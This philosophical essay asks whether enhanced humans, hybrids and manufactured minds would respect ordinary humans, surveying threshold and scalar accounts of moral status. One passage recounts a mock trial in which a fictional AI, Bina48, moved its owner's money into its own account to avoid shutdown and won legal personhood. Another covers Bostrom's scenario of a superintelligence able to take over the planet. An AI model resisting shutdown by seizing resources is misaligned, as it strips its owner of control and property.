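# Enhanced and Superintelligent Descendants: Would They Respect Ordinary Humans?

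## Enhanced, hybrid and manufactured descendants, and the ways they could be unequal

Genetic engineering, brain implants and artificial intelligence may one day give humanity descendants whose abilities differ sharply from those of anyone now alive. Some would be humans with altered genes, some would think partly with devices, and some would be machines or copies of brains running on computers. Philosophers, lawyers and policy advisers have argued for more than two decades about what such beings would owe ordinary people and how they would actually treat them.

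Suppose that a small town has four residents of different kinds. The first is an ordinary woman. The second is a man whose parents had his genes altered when he was an embryo, and he learns quickly and almost never falls ill. The third is a woman with a brain implant that stores much of what she knows. The fourth is a mind that engineers built, which runs on a rack of computers. They share a school, a court and elections, and their differences cause problems in all three. The woman with the implant takes four minutes to finish a history exam that the ordinary woman finds difficult. If the built mind damages someone's property, the court must decide whether to put it on trial or make its builders pay. If it copies itself nine hundred times just before the mayoral election, the town clerk must decide whether each copy can vote.

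### Three kinds of descendant

The man with altered genes is an enhanced human. An enhancement is a change to the body or brain that raises an ability above what the person would otherwise have, rather than treating an illness. An unenhanced human has had no such change and has abilities within today's human range. McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, distinguishes changes to ordinary body cells, which end with the person who has them, from changes to eggs, sperm or early embryos, which affect later generations. An advantage given to an embryo could therefore pass down through a family, much as land can.

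The woman with the implant is a hybrid because her mind depends on both living tissue and a device. A pacemaker would not make her a hybrid, since it regulates her heartbeat and has no role in her thinking.

The mind behind the library is a manufactured being, a category that includes AI systems, robots and running copies of a particular person's brain. Nobody gave birth to it, so it is a "descendant" only in a loose sense. The word fits a copied brain best, because the copy would start out with one person's memories and character and might regard that person's childhood as its own. An AI system that learned from human writing inherits language and a good deal of culture, but no body. All of these beings are connected to humanity because humans made them and because they might come to fill the places in work and government that human children would otherwise have filled.

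Writers on the subject use "posthuman" for a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose basic abilities far exceed those of any present human. McIntosh sees no reason to expect a single successor species, since many technologies, from the genetic to the cybernetic, could produce posthumans. Posthumans would then be unequal to one another as well as to ordinary humans. For example, a person with an implant may remember more than a person with altered genes but tire sooner, and a manufactured mind may be better than both at algebra but unable to carry a chair upstairs.

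### What it means to count morally

Moral status is harder to determine than ability, which an exam or a stopwatch can measure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum start from whether a being matters morally for its own sake. A dog does if there is some reason, for the dog's sake, to spare it pain. A fingernail does not, so its owner may cut it up and throw it away without giving a reason. A being that matters in this way has moral standing, and its moral status is how much it counts compared with others that have standing.

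The highest grade is full moral status. Its core is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even for the benefit of others. Philosophers call this protection inviolability. Some add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. A school cook has to share food fairly among the children, for example, but Jaworska and Tannenbaum remark that a farmer need not worry about fairness when feeding cows and chickens.

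In this literature, a person is a being with the capacities that philosophers think confer full moral status, such as acting on reasons and answering to others for what one does. A Martian or an artificial mind could be a person, but a newborn baby does not yet have these capacities. Most people still believe that newborns and humans with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status, while most animals do not. Jaworska and Tannenbaum survey the theories and find none that fully explains why. Arguments about where posthumans would rank therefore rely on an unsettled account of why humans rank where they do.

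The capacities also come in degrees. Anyone who grounds moral status in reasoning, for example, must justify how much reasoning is enough, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* treats this demand as central to the subject. One answer is a threshold above which every being has the same status. If the threshold is the capacity to recognise things as valuable, then a being that could recognise only one valuable thing, and only rarely, would have the same status as a being that recognised hundreds. The rival view is scalar, meaning that status rises with the capacity. This view needs no threshold, but if status depended on intelligence, more intelligent people would already have a stronger right not to be killed than less intelligent people, and few will accept that.

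On a scalar view of this kind, the man with altered genes has higher moral status than the ordinary woman as soon as he can out-think her. A threshold view gives them equal status unless there is a higher threshold that only he meets, and defenders of thresholds disagree about whether there could be one. The philosopher Dick Timmer distinguishes two ways a resident could rank higher. The reasons to protect that resident's rights and interests might be stronger, so that a rescuer should reach the built mind first. Or the resident might have additional interests that count morally, such as an interest in keeping its memory free of other people's edits.

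### Inequalities of ability, status and power

Enhanced descendants could be unequal to ordinary humans in ability, in moral status, and in legal or political power. Any one of these inequalities can exist without the other two, but people who worry about such descendants tend to assume that cleverer beings would be worth more, and that beings worth more would be in charge.

*Weak transhumanism*, a paper on moderate and radical enhancement, includes the example of someone who can run at 100 miles per hour. This enhancement is radical, but it is no reason to think that the runner counts for more than anyone else or should get a second vote. Low ability need not reduce status either. McMahan (2009) observes in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that people commonly believe humans with very limited cognitive abilities are as inviolable as everyone else. Enhancement also need not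 widen the gaps in ability. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, describe supporters who think it may be morally required in order to level the playing field, because nature distributes talents and genetic advantages so unevenly.

Two beings can differ in moral status even when ability doesn't explain the difference. A grown dog can find its own way home, which a newborn baby can't do, and neither can vote, but most people think the baby counts for far more. For a clearer case, suppose that the built mind in the town reasons exactly as well as the ordinary woman and has the same legal rights, but has no experiences of any kind. Many philosophers would deny that it has any moral standing.

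People with equal abilities and equal moral status have often had unequal power. Many countries, for example, kept the vote from women and racial minorities who were as able as the men who had it. Those men often denied that the others had equal moral status, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum point out, but their denial did not lower it. Children have less ability and less power than adults, yet they have full moral status. A seven-year-old cannot vote, and her parents may overrule her for her own good.

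A court can grant legal power in an afternoon. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* (Farman, 2019) describes a mock trial that Terasem, a group that hopes to defeat death through technology, held before a real judge on 10 December 2007. In the fictional case, a veteran named Charlie Fairfax had bought an AI, Bina48, to help operate his artificial arm. He made ten million dollars in an online game with its help, then planned to shut it down. Bina48 moved the money to its own account, and Fairfax sued. The judge wondered whether this amounted to "suing a toaster oven", but eventually declared Bina48 a juridical person, and the audience cheered. Farman notes that nobody showed any concern for the amputee. The ruling protected Bina48 against disposal, but did not make it more intelligent or give it any experience it might have lacked.

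The three inequalities may well reinforce one another. More able descendants can earn the money to buy further ability, and the powerful write the rules about whose interests count, but each of these links needs its own evidence.

### What they would owe, and what they would do

Respecting ordinary humans here means treating them the way full moral status requires. Whether posthumans would owe them this respect is a moral question, separate from predicting whether posthumans would give it.

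Whether posthumans would owe ordinary humans respect depends partly on the moral status of ordinary humans and partly on what the posthumans are like. Jaworska and Tannenbaum describe the reasons that come with full moral status as impartial, meaning that they apply to every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian. So if ordinary humans keep their full status, any posthuman that can act on moral reasons owes them respect, whatever its origin. A machine that could not act on such reasons would owe them nothing, though its makers might owe them a great deal.

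None of this shows how anyone would behave. Slaveholders owed respect to the people they enslaved and did not give it, while a machine with no duties might treat people well for centuries because its makers had trained it to.

Writers do not always distinguish how posthumans would treat ordinary humans from whether posthumans would have higher moral status. The legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, in a passage that McIntosh quotes, expect posthumans to see ordinary humans as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". Even if this forecast came true, it would not show that ordinary humans were inferior. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argues that "post-persons", beings who outrank persons morally, are possible and that creating them would be bad. A post-person might outrank the ordinary woman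 and still be kind to her. The town would also have to work out what she owes to the mind behind the library and whether she is likely to provide it.

### How separate worries became one subject

Biotechnology, computing and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) had each caused anxiety. In December 2001, the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a workshop that considered them together. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), which gave the field the abbreviation NBIC, for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science.

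Their case for treating the four fields as one was largely physical. Bainbridge and Roco (2005), in *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, point out that DNA is about three nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, that some transistors had shrunk to fifty nanometres, and that the gaps between nerve cells are also on this scale. Tools and ideas from one field can therefore be used in another. If that is right, a single research policy could produce enhanced humans, hybrids and manufactured minds, and it makes sense to ask about them together. The 2002 report already did so in places. One passage listed brain implants and the role of robots in society among the matters that wholly new ethical principles might govern. Another predicted that a broad consensus on the ethics would form as the work progressed.

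The European Commission convened 25 experts, who reported in July 2004. In *Converging Technologies*, their rapporteur, Nordmann (2004), rejected "improving human performance" as the overall goal and proposed that research start from agreed social purposes, such as treating obesity or translating between Europe's languages. The group preferred engineering "for" the mind and body, meaning better tools and surroundings, to engineering "of" them. It also judged that European law was unready for technological changes to the human body or mind. How much pressure would parents who bought an advantage for their child put on everyone else? Should the ban on doping in sport extend to people competing for a job?

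The experts also doubted that everyone would want to be enhanced. Nordmann includes a science fiction story in which brain implants go on sale. One in twenty implants never works, and another one in twenty users loses access within three months. Half of the remaining users have to stop what they are doing and concentrate, and a few go mad. The product fails because a voice-controlled wristband already does the same job. The story is not evidence, but it illustrates why an enhancement might not spread merely because it confers an advantage.

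Some of the European response was an effort to stand apart from the United States. A speaker at a London meeting on the 2004 report, writing in Soft Machines' *Converging technologies in Europe and the USA*, was struck by how much of the debate concerned this aim. The group's approach came to be taken for the official EU one, even though several Commission officials had quite different ideas, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on a later research project.

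*Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies* (Berloznik, Casert and colleagues, 2006), a report for the European Parliament, set out the opposing camps in the debate over enhancement. James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association held that opposing enhancement denied people a human right. The computer scientist Bill Joy thought that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and others feared that ordinary people would become a subspecies beneath those who had merged with machines. Berloznik and colleagues credited both camps with giving an early warning, but criticised both for taking exponential progress for granted.

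These official inquiries dealt mainly with what governments should fund and forbid. Writers have given five main answers to the question of what the resulting beings would owe ordinary humans and whether they would honour it. Annas, Andrews and Isasi are among those who argue that changing human nature would destroy the basis of equal rights. The philosopher Allen Buchanan holds that personhood is a threshold with no higher status above it, so all persons stay equal however much some are enhanced. Agar is among those who think that some descendants could rank above ordinary persons. Others accept, or even welcome, the prospect that better successors may replace humanity. The fifth view is that respect depends on roughly equal power, so ordinary humans could not count on it from beings that had nothing to gain or fear from them.

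## The view that changing human nature would end equal rights

People who claim equal rights usually appeal to the fact that they are human. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights applies to every human being, whatever their talents. Some opponents of enhancement conclude that equal rights depend on human nature staying roughly as it is. They argue that if technology gave some people a different nature, the reason for treating the strong and the weak alike would disappear.

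### Fukuyama and the human essence

In *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk about his book of the same name, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) starts from a remark by Thomas Jefferson. Near the end of his life, Jefferson wrote that nature had not produced some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred to ride them". Fukuyama treats this as a factual claim. In 1776 women and African Americans had no political rights because the men in charge thought they lacked the necessary intelligence or temperament. On his account, rights spread as people discovered that this belief was false, and modern anthropology and molecular biology confirmed that humans are a fairly uniform species.

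Genetic enhancement could make the old belief true. Rich parents would buy improvements first, turning their social advantages into biological ones. Musicians might choose musical children, and athletes might choose athletic ones, until humanity had split into something like separate species.

Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, a short article about the movement that wants to overcome human biological limits, put the argument in more philosophical terms. It has three steps:

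1. People have equal rights because they share a "human essence that dwarfs manifest differences in skin color, beauty, and even intelligence".
2. Enhancement sets out to modify that essence.
3. People who have become superior may therefore claim superior rights.

His third step is a question: what rights would the enhanced claim, and what rights would they have, compared with the people left behind? He also expects the change to be hard to resist, because once some people move ahead, those who don't follow will be at a serious disadvantage. Citizens of the poorest countries probably could not follow.

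In his book Fukuyama calls the essence "Factor X". He thinks people could damage it unintentionally, because human traits are connected. Without aggression, he says, people could not defend themselves, and without jealousy they would not feel love. Someone who removed one trait could not predict how the others would change.

At the 2002 talk, an audience member objected that people are already born with very different abilities, yet the law treats them as equals. Fukuyama replied that today's differences do not sort people into identifiable groups and that they fade over generations. For example, he said a tycoon's son has about an equal chance of being a good-for-nothing.

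This reply is more convincing than the argument about essence and does not depend on it. It implies that equality survives partly because talent is scattered and no family can reliably pass it on. Engineered talent might be easier to pass on, but children inherit only half of each parent's genes, so an enhanced family that married outsiders would have to keep paying for new alterations. Fukuyama also accepts that a government might respond by raising the abilities of children at the bottom. *Normal Human Variation*, a paper on the enhancement debate, applies the levelling argument mentioned earlier to enhancement within the normal range.

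### A shared essence or shared capacities?

In *Transhumanism*, a reply to Fukuyama's article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) identifies three assumptions in the argument: that a unique human essence exists, that only those who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He doubts the first because the human gene pool is always changing and research keeps showing how similar people are to other apes. Against the second, he imagines a visitor from outer space who is conscious and can act morally. Few people would deny her moral status just because she lacked a human essence.

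Bostrom allows that "essence" could mean something broader, such as the capacity for moral agency. On that meaning, the third assumption fails, because a longer life, a better memory and more control over one's emotions would not take that capacity away. Buchanan's account of equality also rests on a shared capacity. In *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn From Considering Their Possibility?*, Neiders (2015) compares this capacity to a driving licence, which gives the best drivers no more rights than mediocre ones.

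Another difficulty is that Fukuyama says the human essence dwarfs differences in intelligence, so it is hard to see why adding intelligence should threaten that essence. If intelligence is part of the essence, existing differences in intelligence should threaten equality too.

The appeal to human nature has the clear advantage of covering everyone now alive, including newborn babies and severely impaired adults, whose full moral status is hard to explain by capacities alone. One way to keep this advantage is to treat being human as sufficient but not necessary for equal rights. Moral agency could then also be sufficient, so both a baby and the visitor from space would qualify. Fukuyama's remark that "simply being human entitles a person" to equality is compatible with this, because it does not exclude anyone else.

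That solution shows how altered people could keep equal rights, but not whether they could be entitled to more, which was Fukuyama's question. Bostrom's visitor from space has the same moral status as a human, and the example gives no reason to rule out another visitor with a higher status.

### The prediction of genocide and the treaty to prevent it

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, agree that human rights depend on membership of a single species. They regard cloning and heritable genetic changes as potential crimes against humanity because these techniques could alter the foundation of those rights. As quoted earlier, they forecast that posthumans would see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, but they add that ordinary humans might see the danger coming and kill the posthumans first. They call this a "predictable potential for genocide",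 and on that basis they describe species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

Their evidence is thin. They support the scenario by citing the biologist Lee Silver, who forecast a division between the "GenRich" and the "naturals", and a series of novels by Nancy Kress. A novel can't show how likely such a conflict is. They support the claimed motive by pointing to history, in which people have repeatedly used differences between groups to justify genocide. This is better evidence, although the killers in those cases were not a biologically superior species and often invented or exaggerated the differences. The history shows that people can commit genocide without any real gap in ability, but not that a real gap would make it likely. If anything, it gives more support to the prediction that ordinary humans would attack first, since only they have committed genocide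 before.

The joint paper says that posthumans would "likely" take this view of ordinary humans, but in another text from 2002, which Neiders quotes, Annas wrote that they would "inevitably" do so.

Annas and colleagues dismissed the idea of enhancing everyone together, so that no gap opened, as "pie in the sky", because by their figures fewer than one person in ten had access to modern medical care. They instead proposed a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, whose text participants had discussed at a Boston University conference in September 2001.

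The treaty would have required governments to prohibit two acts, using criminal law among other means: starting a pregnancy with embryos or reproductive cells intentionally altered in a heritable way, and starting a pregnancy by cloning. Governments would also have had to supervise fertility clinics and embryo laboratories. A conference of member states and a permanent secretariat would have overseen the system, and no country could have joined while exempting itself from some of the terms. The lawyers wanted a monitoring body that would publicly denounce violators and wanted both acts to become international crimes.

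The lawyers wanted a ban partly to shift the burden of proof. Anyone who wished to alter the species would first have to persuade the world to change the law. They thought that no scientist or company had the right to make such a decision, and that it should belong to a body representing everyone on the planet.

The draft's preamble expresses concern that genetically altered people might lose their human rights, but derives those rights from "our common humanity". Someone could cite that phrase to deny rights to a child born in breach of the treaty, and none of the six articles protects such a child. The treaty would also have covered only reproduction. In the town described earlier, it would have prevented the birth of the man with altered genes but would not have affected the woman with the implant or the built mind.

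The United Nations took up only a narrower proposal from France and Germany for a ban on cloning to produce children. Almost all the countries at the first meeting supported such a ban, but the United States would accept one only if it also covered cloning embryos for research. On 6 November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the discussion for two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) still uses the argument from equality, defending existing bans as protecting "the fundamental equality of all people".

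### Habermas on designed children

Fukuyama and the three lawyers worry that enhanced people would look down on everyone else. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) worries instead that an enhanced child might be unable to see itself as the equal of the people who designed it.

Suppose that the parents of the man with altered genes wanted him to become a mathematician. If they had pushed him into extra lessons instead, he could have argued with them, and as an adult he could have thought through their motives and freed himself from their expectations, but he cannot argue with his genes. Habermas sees no problem if the man happens to love mathematics. But if he hates it, he must live with an intention that he rejects and cannot undo, and he may find it hard to think of himself as the "undivided author of his own life".

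Habermas's second point is that he believes equal respect presupposes that nobody depends on another person in the irreversible way a designed person depends on the designer. Children outgrow their dependence on their parents and may later fill the same roles. They will always owe their existence to their parents, but parents who leave the genes to chance have not decided what their child will be like. A designed person can never change places with the designer. Drawing on Hannah Arendt's idea that each birth is a new beginning, Habermas also suggests that people may need a beginning outside anyone else's control in order to feel free.

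He is frank about the weakness of his case. He asks why people should not get used to having been designed, as they got used to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin. He says only that we "cannot rule out" the harm he describes, and concedes that his concern about how humans understand themselves as a species does not immediately provide a conclusive moral argument.

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replied that a woman whose parents chose her genes has as much choice over her life as one whose genes came about by chance, and may have more if the changes improved her health or self-control. This is true, but it only partly answers Habermas, who cares less about how many options she has than about whose intentions shaped her. Bostrom also points out that people in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and were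 entirely wrong. The comparison shows that children can cope with an unusual origin, but standard fertility treatment does not design a child's talents, so it does not test the case that troubles Habermas most.

Another of Bostrom's replies, to the philosopher Hans Jonas, is a stronger objection. Later generations will probably have better technology than their parents, so people who dislike their alterations may be able to reverse them. The dependence would then not be permanent, although people could not get back a childhood spent on unwanted mathematics.

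Even permanent dependence need not make people unequal as citizens. The man with altered genes can sue his parents, vote against them or refuse to see them. Chance also gives people unequal power to direct their own lives. *Normal Human Variation* observes that the capacities behind autonomy have a biological basis and are far from ideal in many people. Habermas has identified a way some designed children might suffer, but this harm would fall far short of ending equal rights.

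His worry applies more strongly to the built mind, whose engineers might have chosen all its dispositions, including whether it resents having been designed. But it might be able to rewrite itself, which no embryo can do.

### Which changes would be forbidden?

Anyone who wants to protect human nature by law has to decide which changes would damage it, and opponents of enhancement disagree about this. Fukuyama accepts heritable treatments, such as replacing the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, but rejects attempts to improve the species. Annas and colleagues would forbid every intentional heritable change. Habermas would let parents prevent extreme evils that almost anyone would want to avoid, because they can reasonably assume the child would consent.

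Cherry and Fan describe a Confucian account that sets a different limit. Jianhui Li and Yaming Li hold that genetic technology must not transform the essence of humanity. They would still allow people to enhance intelligence and emotional connectedness, because these help in cultivating virtue, but they object to giving people wings or fur. They regard greater intelligence, which Fukuyama fears might destroy equality, as a way of fulfilling human nature.

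Fukuyama's account of human nature does not support his line between treatment and enhancement, though the line may be sensible. *Enhancing the collectivist critique* objects that he gives no reason why enhancement should endanger Factor X when treatment does not. His warning about linked traits does not separate the two either, since a treatment that removed violent impulses could also have unforeseen effects. Tobey, in *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement*, lists circularity and incompleteness among the faults of Factor X. If Factor X is simply whatever gives humans their dignity, it is circular to warn that losing it would cost them their dignity, and the warning does not help a regulator decide which genes to leave alone.

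A government could still draw a line for other reasons. Fukuyama mentions safety, since an alteration might have a side effect that appears only when the child is sixty. He also argues that regulation can work. In the early 1990s, South Korea had 122 male births for every 100 female births because parents were selecting boys, and the ratio moved back towards normal after the authorities began to enforce the law. These are good reasons to regulate, but they don't depend on the existence of a human essence.

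### Bostrom's two fears and the problem of power

Bostrom's main aim in his 2005 paper is to separate the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade us from the fear that posthumans would endanger ordinary humans.

The first fear is prominent in the work of the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thinks that complete control over human nature would turn man into "a contented cow" and cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a warning. Bostrom answers that the people in Huxley's novel are not posthuman, and that their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them. He also denies that nature is a reliable guide to what is worth keeping, since it has given us cancer, dementia and a tendency to murder one another.

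Bostrom then distinguishes two meanings of dignity. It can mean moral status, in particular the right to a basic level of respect, or it can mean excellence, which people have in very different degrees. Posthumans could have dignity in both senses, and Bostrom sees no reason why ordinary humans should lose theirs as a result. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, and he finds no evidence that including one group requires excluding another.

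That history is encouraging, but the excluded groups were asking for the same status as everyone else. It does not show what would happen if newcomers asked for a higher status. Bostrom shows that humans and posthumans could both have dignity, and that ordinary humans have good reason to recognise it in posthumans, but whether posthumans would recognise it in ordinary humans is a separate question.

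On the second fear, Bostrom relies on institutions. Societies always face the risk that one group will decide to enslave or kill another, and they have created laws and police forces to prevent it. These work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. He also doubts that two separate species would emerge. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with unmodified people, so no obvious line would divide them into opposing sides. He notes that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could already unite against the shortest tenth but do not.

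The example is less reassuring than it looks, because tall people have no common cause and height does not help anyone plan a coup or outwit a detective. The police can restrain a strong or clever criminal because together they are stronger and better informed. Bostrom is right that this does not require equal abilities, but the inequality must stay within some limit, which he does not specify. Institutions can also be part of the danger, since modern states have used their laws and police to persecute and kill minorities.

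Bostrom briefly considers a being, or a small group of beings, powerful enough to take over the planet. He called the scenario science fiction, but thought in 2005 that superintelligent machines might raise this concern within a few decades. Anyone who tried to create such a being would have a duty to make sure it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. The programmer of a supposedly friendly superintelligence should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than not launching it.

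With these requirements, Bostrom shifts from relying on institutions to relying on a being's character. The police could not protect ordinary humans from a being that could take over the planet, so the humans' safety would depend on whether it wanted to treat them well. He does not explain how its creator could check its motives in advance, who would judge whether the case for launching it was strong enough, or what ordinary humans could do if the judge was wrong.

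## The view that all persons stay equal, however much some are enhanced

Bostrom's example of a visitor from outer space left open whether some other being could have a higher moral status than a person. In 2009 Allen Buchanan gave a reason to doubt that one could. He thinks personhood is probably the highest moral status. If so, ordinary humans can remain the equals of enhanced ones even if no one is prevented from being enhanced.

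### Buchanan's threshold

Buchanan's argument has five steps:

1. A person is a being who can be accountable for reasons, meaning that it can give reasons for what it does and respond to the reasons that others give. Persons have a high moral status, which makes them inviolable or nearly so.
2. This capacity is a threshold, so having more than enough of it brings no extra status.
3. People already differ widely in how well they reason, without differing in moral status.
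4. Enhancement would raise people further above a threshold that they have already passed.
5. An enhanced person is therefore still a person, with the same status as everyone else.

The first step comes from Kant and from later philosophers, such as T. M. Scanlon, who think that morality concerns what people can justify to one another. If the man with altered genes backs his car into the ordinary woman's fence, she can ask him why, reject a poor excuse and expect him to pay for the damage. He could ask the same of her if she hit his fence. He may be quicker to find the flaw in an excuse, but both of them can demand and provide justifications, while a fox that digs under the fence can do neither.

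The next two steps rest on what Buchanan calls the moral equality assumption: anyone who qualifies as a person has the same moral status as every other person. Most people already accept this about the humans they know. A lonely, forgetful retired man who is no longer useful to anybody has as strong a right not to be killed as a brilliant thirty-year-old surgeon. Anyone who thinks engineered intelligence would raise a person's status has to explain why natural intelligence has never done so.

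This is a good challenge, but everyone in the comparison falls within the present human range. Water is as liquid at ninety degrees as at twenty, but it doesn't follow that heating never turns water into steam. Buchanan needs a strong threshold, above which no gain in ability could raise status. The equality of existing people fits a weak threshold just as well, where small gains above it make no difference to status but a large enough gain may.

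Buchanan adds that he finds it hard to imagine what a higher threshold would be like. Terrill (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, replies that something may be possible even if we cannot imagine it. Agar goes further, arguing in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that beings who lack a given status cannot adequately describe what it takes to have it. For example, a dog could not explain what it is to be accountable for reasons. The critics are right that Buchanan's difficulty is weak evidence, although they have not yet described a higher status either.

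Buchanan also compares his view with a rival on which moral status depends on a being's interests. He thinks the rival view fits badly with the common belief that persons rank above rats. His own view also protects ordinary people whatever enhancement produces. On the rival view, enhanced people might have stronger interests that outweigh everyone else's. The protection his view offers is a reason to hope Buchanan is right, but it is not evidence that he is. Terrill quotes the bioethicist Sarah Chan, who calls the belief that all ordinary humans are equal a political "comfort blanket".

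### Citizenship for every kind of person

Five years before Buchanan's paper, the transhumanist James Hughes drew a political conclusion from a similar idea. His *Humanism for personhood* (2004) replied to Annas and Andrews, who had tied human rights to membership of the human species. Hughes argued that what matters in human life is the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience. He called the attachment to biological humanity "human-racism" and compared its defenders to people who once insisted that women and Africans were biologically incapable of equality with white men.

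Hughes wanted to extend rights and citizenship to all persons, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine", and to create new global institutions to protect them. In the town, the man with altered genes and the woman with the implant would be citizens, and so would the built mind if it turned out to be a person. His proposal would also avoid the main defect of the treaty that Annas and his colleagues proposed, because a child born with forbidden alterations would have the same claim to citizenship as any other child who became a person.

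However, Hughes and Buchanan mean slightly different things by a person. Hughes uses John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thing at different times and places. A chimpanzee might come close to meeting that definition without being able to answer for its reasons. Hughes therefore takes seriously the claims of great apes, dolphins and whales to "some rough moral parity" with humans, while Buchanan's view would rank them below humans. Locke's definition also excludes newborn babies. Hughes names only foetuses and the brain-dead as human lives that are not persons, but he says that being biologically human is irrelevant, so he cannot count babies as persons simply because they are human.

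His history partly supports him, since people could see that the excluded groups had the necessary capacities without settling what the human essence was. But if people deserve citizenship because of their capacities, an enhanced citizen might claim a larger share of it because her capacities are greater. Hughes needs something like Buchanan's threshold to reject that claim, and his essay does not provide one.

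### DeGrazia's people of 2145

The philosopher David DeGrazia replied to Buchanan in 2012 by describing people who might pass a higher threshold. He imagines the year 2145, when careful genetic changes have produced a separate population within humanity. Its members typically learn ten to twelve languages, because they never lose a small child's ability to absorb them. They remember their early childhoods clearly and can easily detect how their biology and upbringing push them towards a belief.

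Their greatest advantages are moral. They are impartial whenever they ought to be, and they judge as well under stress as at leisure. They give in to temptation so rarely that they regard anyone who does as having a psychological disorder. They are embarrassed to have evolved from creatures so prone to superstition and self-deception.

These people disagree about whether ordinary humans are inviolable. Some think that only reliable moral agents are, so it could be right to sacrifice an ordinary human if the overall benefit were large enough. Others think that being a person is enough for full status, and a few think that all beings capable of feeling count equally.

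DeGrazia argues that the people who rank themselves above ordinary humans have about as good a case as ordinary humans have for ranking themselves above animals, though he does not say which group is right. Buchanan would answer that ordinary humans, unlike animals, can be accountable. DeGrazia replies that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. A young child is too, since adults can expect her not to hit other children. He thinks a big enough difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind, so if a dog ranks lower because it is so much less accountable than an adult, the people of 2145 could rank ordinary adults below themselves for the same reason.

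Buchanan replied that the people of 2145 would be more morally admirable than ordinary humans but would not have a higher moral status. In the same way, a neighbour who never lies or loses his temper deserves more admiration than one who does both every week, but he does not have a stronger right not to be killed. Buchanan also held that not even the most intelligent dog is accountable for reasons to any degree. A dog can learn to stay off the sofa, but it cannot ask whether the rule is fair or explain why it disobeyed.

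He then argued that DeGrazia faces a dilemma. If status rises with every increase in accountability, some people alive today already have higher status than others. If status rises only at a second threshold, DeGrazia must say where that threshold lies, which he has not done.

Buchanan has the stronger argument. DeGrazia's imagined people differ from ordinary humans mainly in how reliably they use a capacity that both have. A bad chess player is still playing chess, which a dog cannot do. The people of 2145 could explain to an ordinary woman why they proposed to experiment on her, and she could understand and object. If they were as impartial as DeGrazia supposes, they would have to consider whether her objection was correct.

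The child is harder for Buchanan to explain than the dog. Children become accountable gradually over several years, so he has trouble saying exactly where his own threshold lies. He therefore cannot dismiss a second, higher threshold merely because its location is vague, although this does not show that one exists. His reply also does not cover a being with an entirely new capacity rather than a better form of accountability.

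DeGrazia himself would rather give up levels of moral status than add one. He tentatively proposes that every being capable of feeling has the same status, and that people should treat beings differently only because their interests, capacities and circumstances differ. His example is a sinking lifeboat that holds four people and a dog. All will drown unless one goes overboard, and nearly everyone agrees that it should be the dog. DeGrazia's explanation is that the dog has less to lose by dying than a person does, which doesn't require giving it a lower status.

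DeGrazia sees an advantage in this approach because ordinary people would not rank below their enhanced descendants. But if the lifeboat held the ordinary woman and four people from 2145, each of whom could expect three hundred years of unusually rich life, the same reasoning implies that she should go overboard, because she has the least to lose. DeGrazia's proposal would spare her the insult of a lower status but might not save her life. Buchanan's would rule out choosing her on those grounds, because it makes each person inviolable regardless of how much they have to lose.

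### Terrill's argument from respect

Terrill argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons is committed to giving some enhanced people a higher status. He considers three possibilities: moral status might have no upper limit, its limit might be above the status that ordinary people now claim, or that status might already be the highest. He accepts the third for the sake of argument because committed defenders of respect for persons tend to prefer it.

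Terrill then adapts a scheme from *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (Douglas, 2013). Douglas also thinks that Buchanan's defence fails. In the scheme, beings with sophisticated mental capacities have full moral status, those with only rudimentary capacities have partial status, and those with no mental capacities, such as rocks, have none. Terrill says that if post-persons existed, their capacities would be sophisticated and those of ordinary people would be rudimentary by comparison. Since nothing can rank above full status, post-persons would have to have it and ordinary people would have to drop to partial status. The belief that ordinary people had full status would turn out to be a "moral fiction".

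Terrill defines post-persons as beings who rank above ordinary persons, so Buchanan would deny that there could be any. Terrill anticipates this objection and replies that the commitment is one of principle. Respecting persons, on Terrill's view, means responding to the worth of their capacities, so treating post-persons as ordinary would be like treating a brilliant mathematician as if she could not do basic arithmetic. But Buchanan can recognise everything the mathematician can do without giving her a higher moral status, just as a university can make her a professor without giving her a stronger right to life than her students.

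The comparison between sophisticated and rudimentary capacities has a second problem. If a fairground ride requires riders to be at least 140 centimetres tall, a girl who is 145 centimetres tall can still ride when taller people join the queue. Similarly, if accountability for reasons gives a being full status, the ordinary woman keeps that status however many cleverer people arrive, because she still has the capacity. Terrill would have to show that the requirement itself was higher than anyone had realised.

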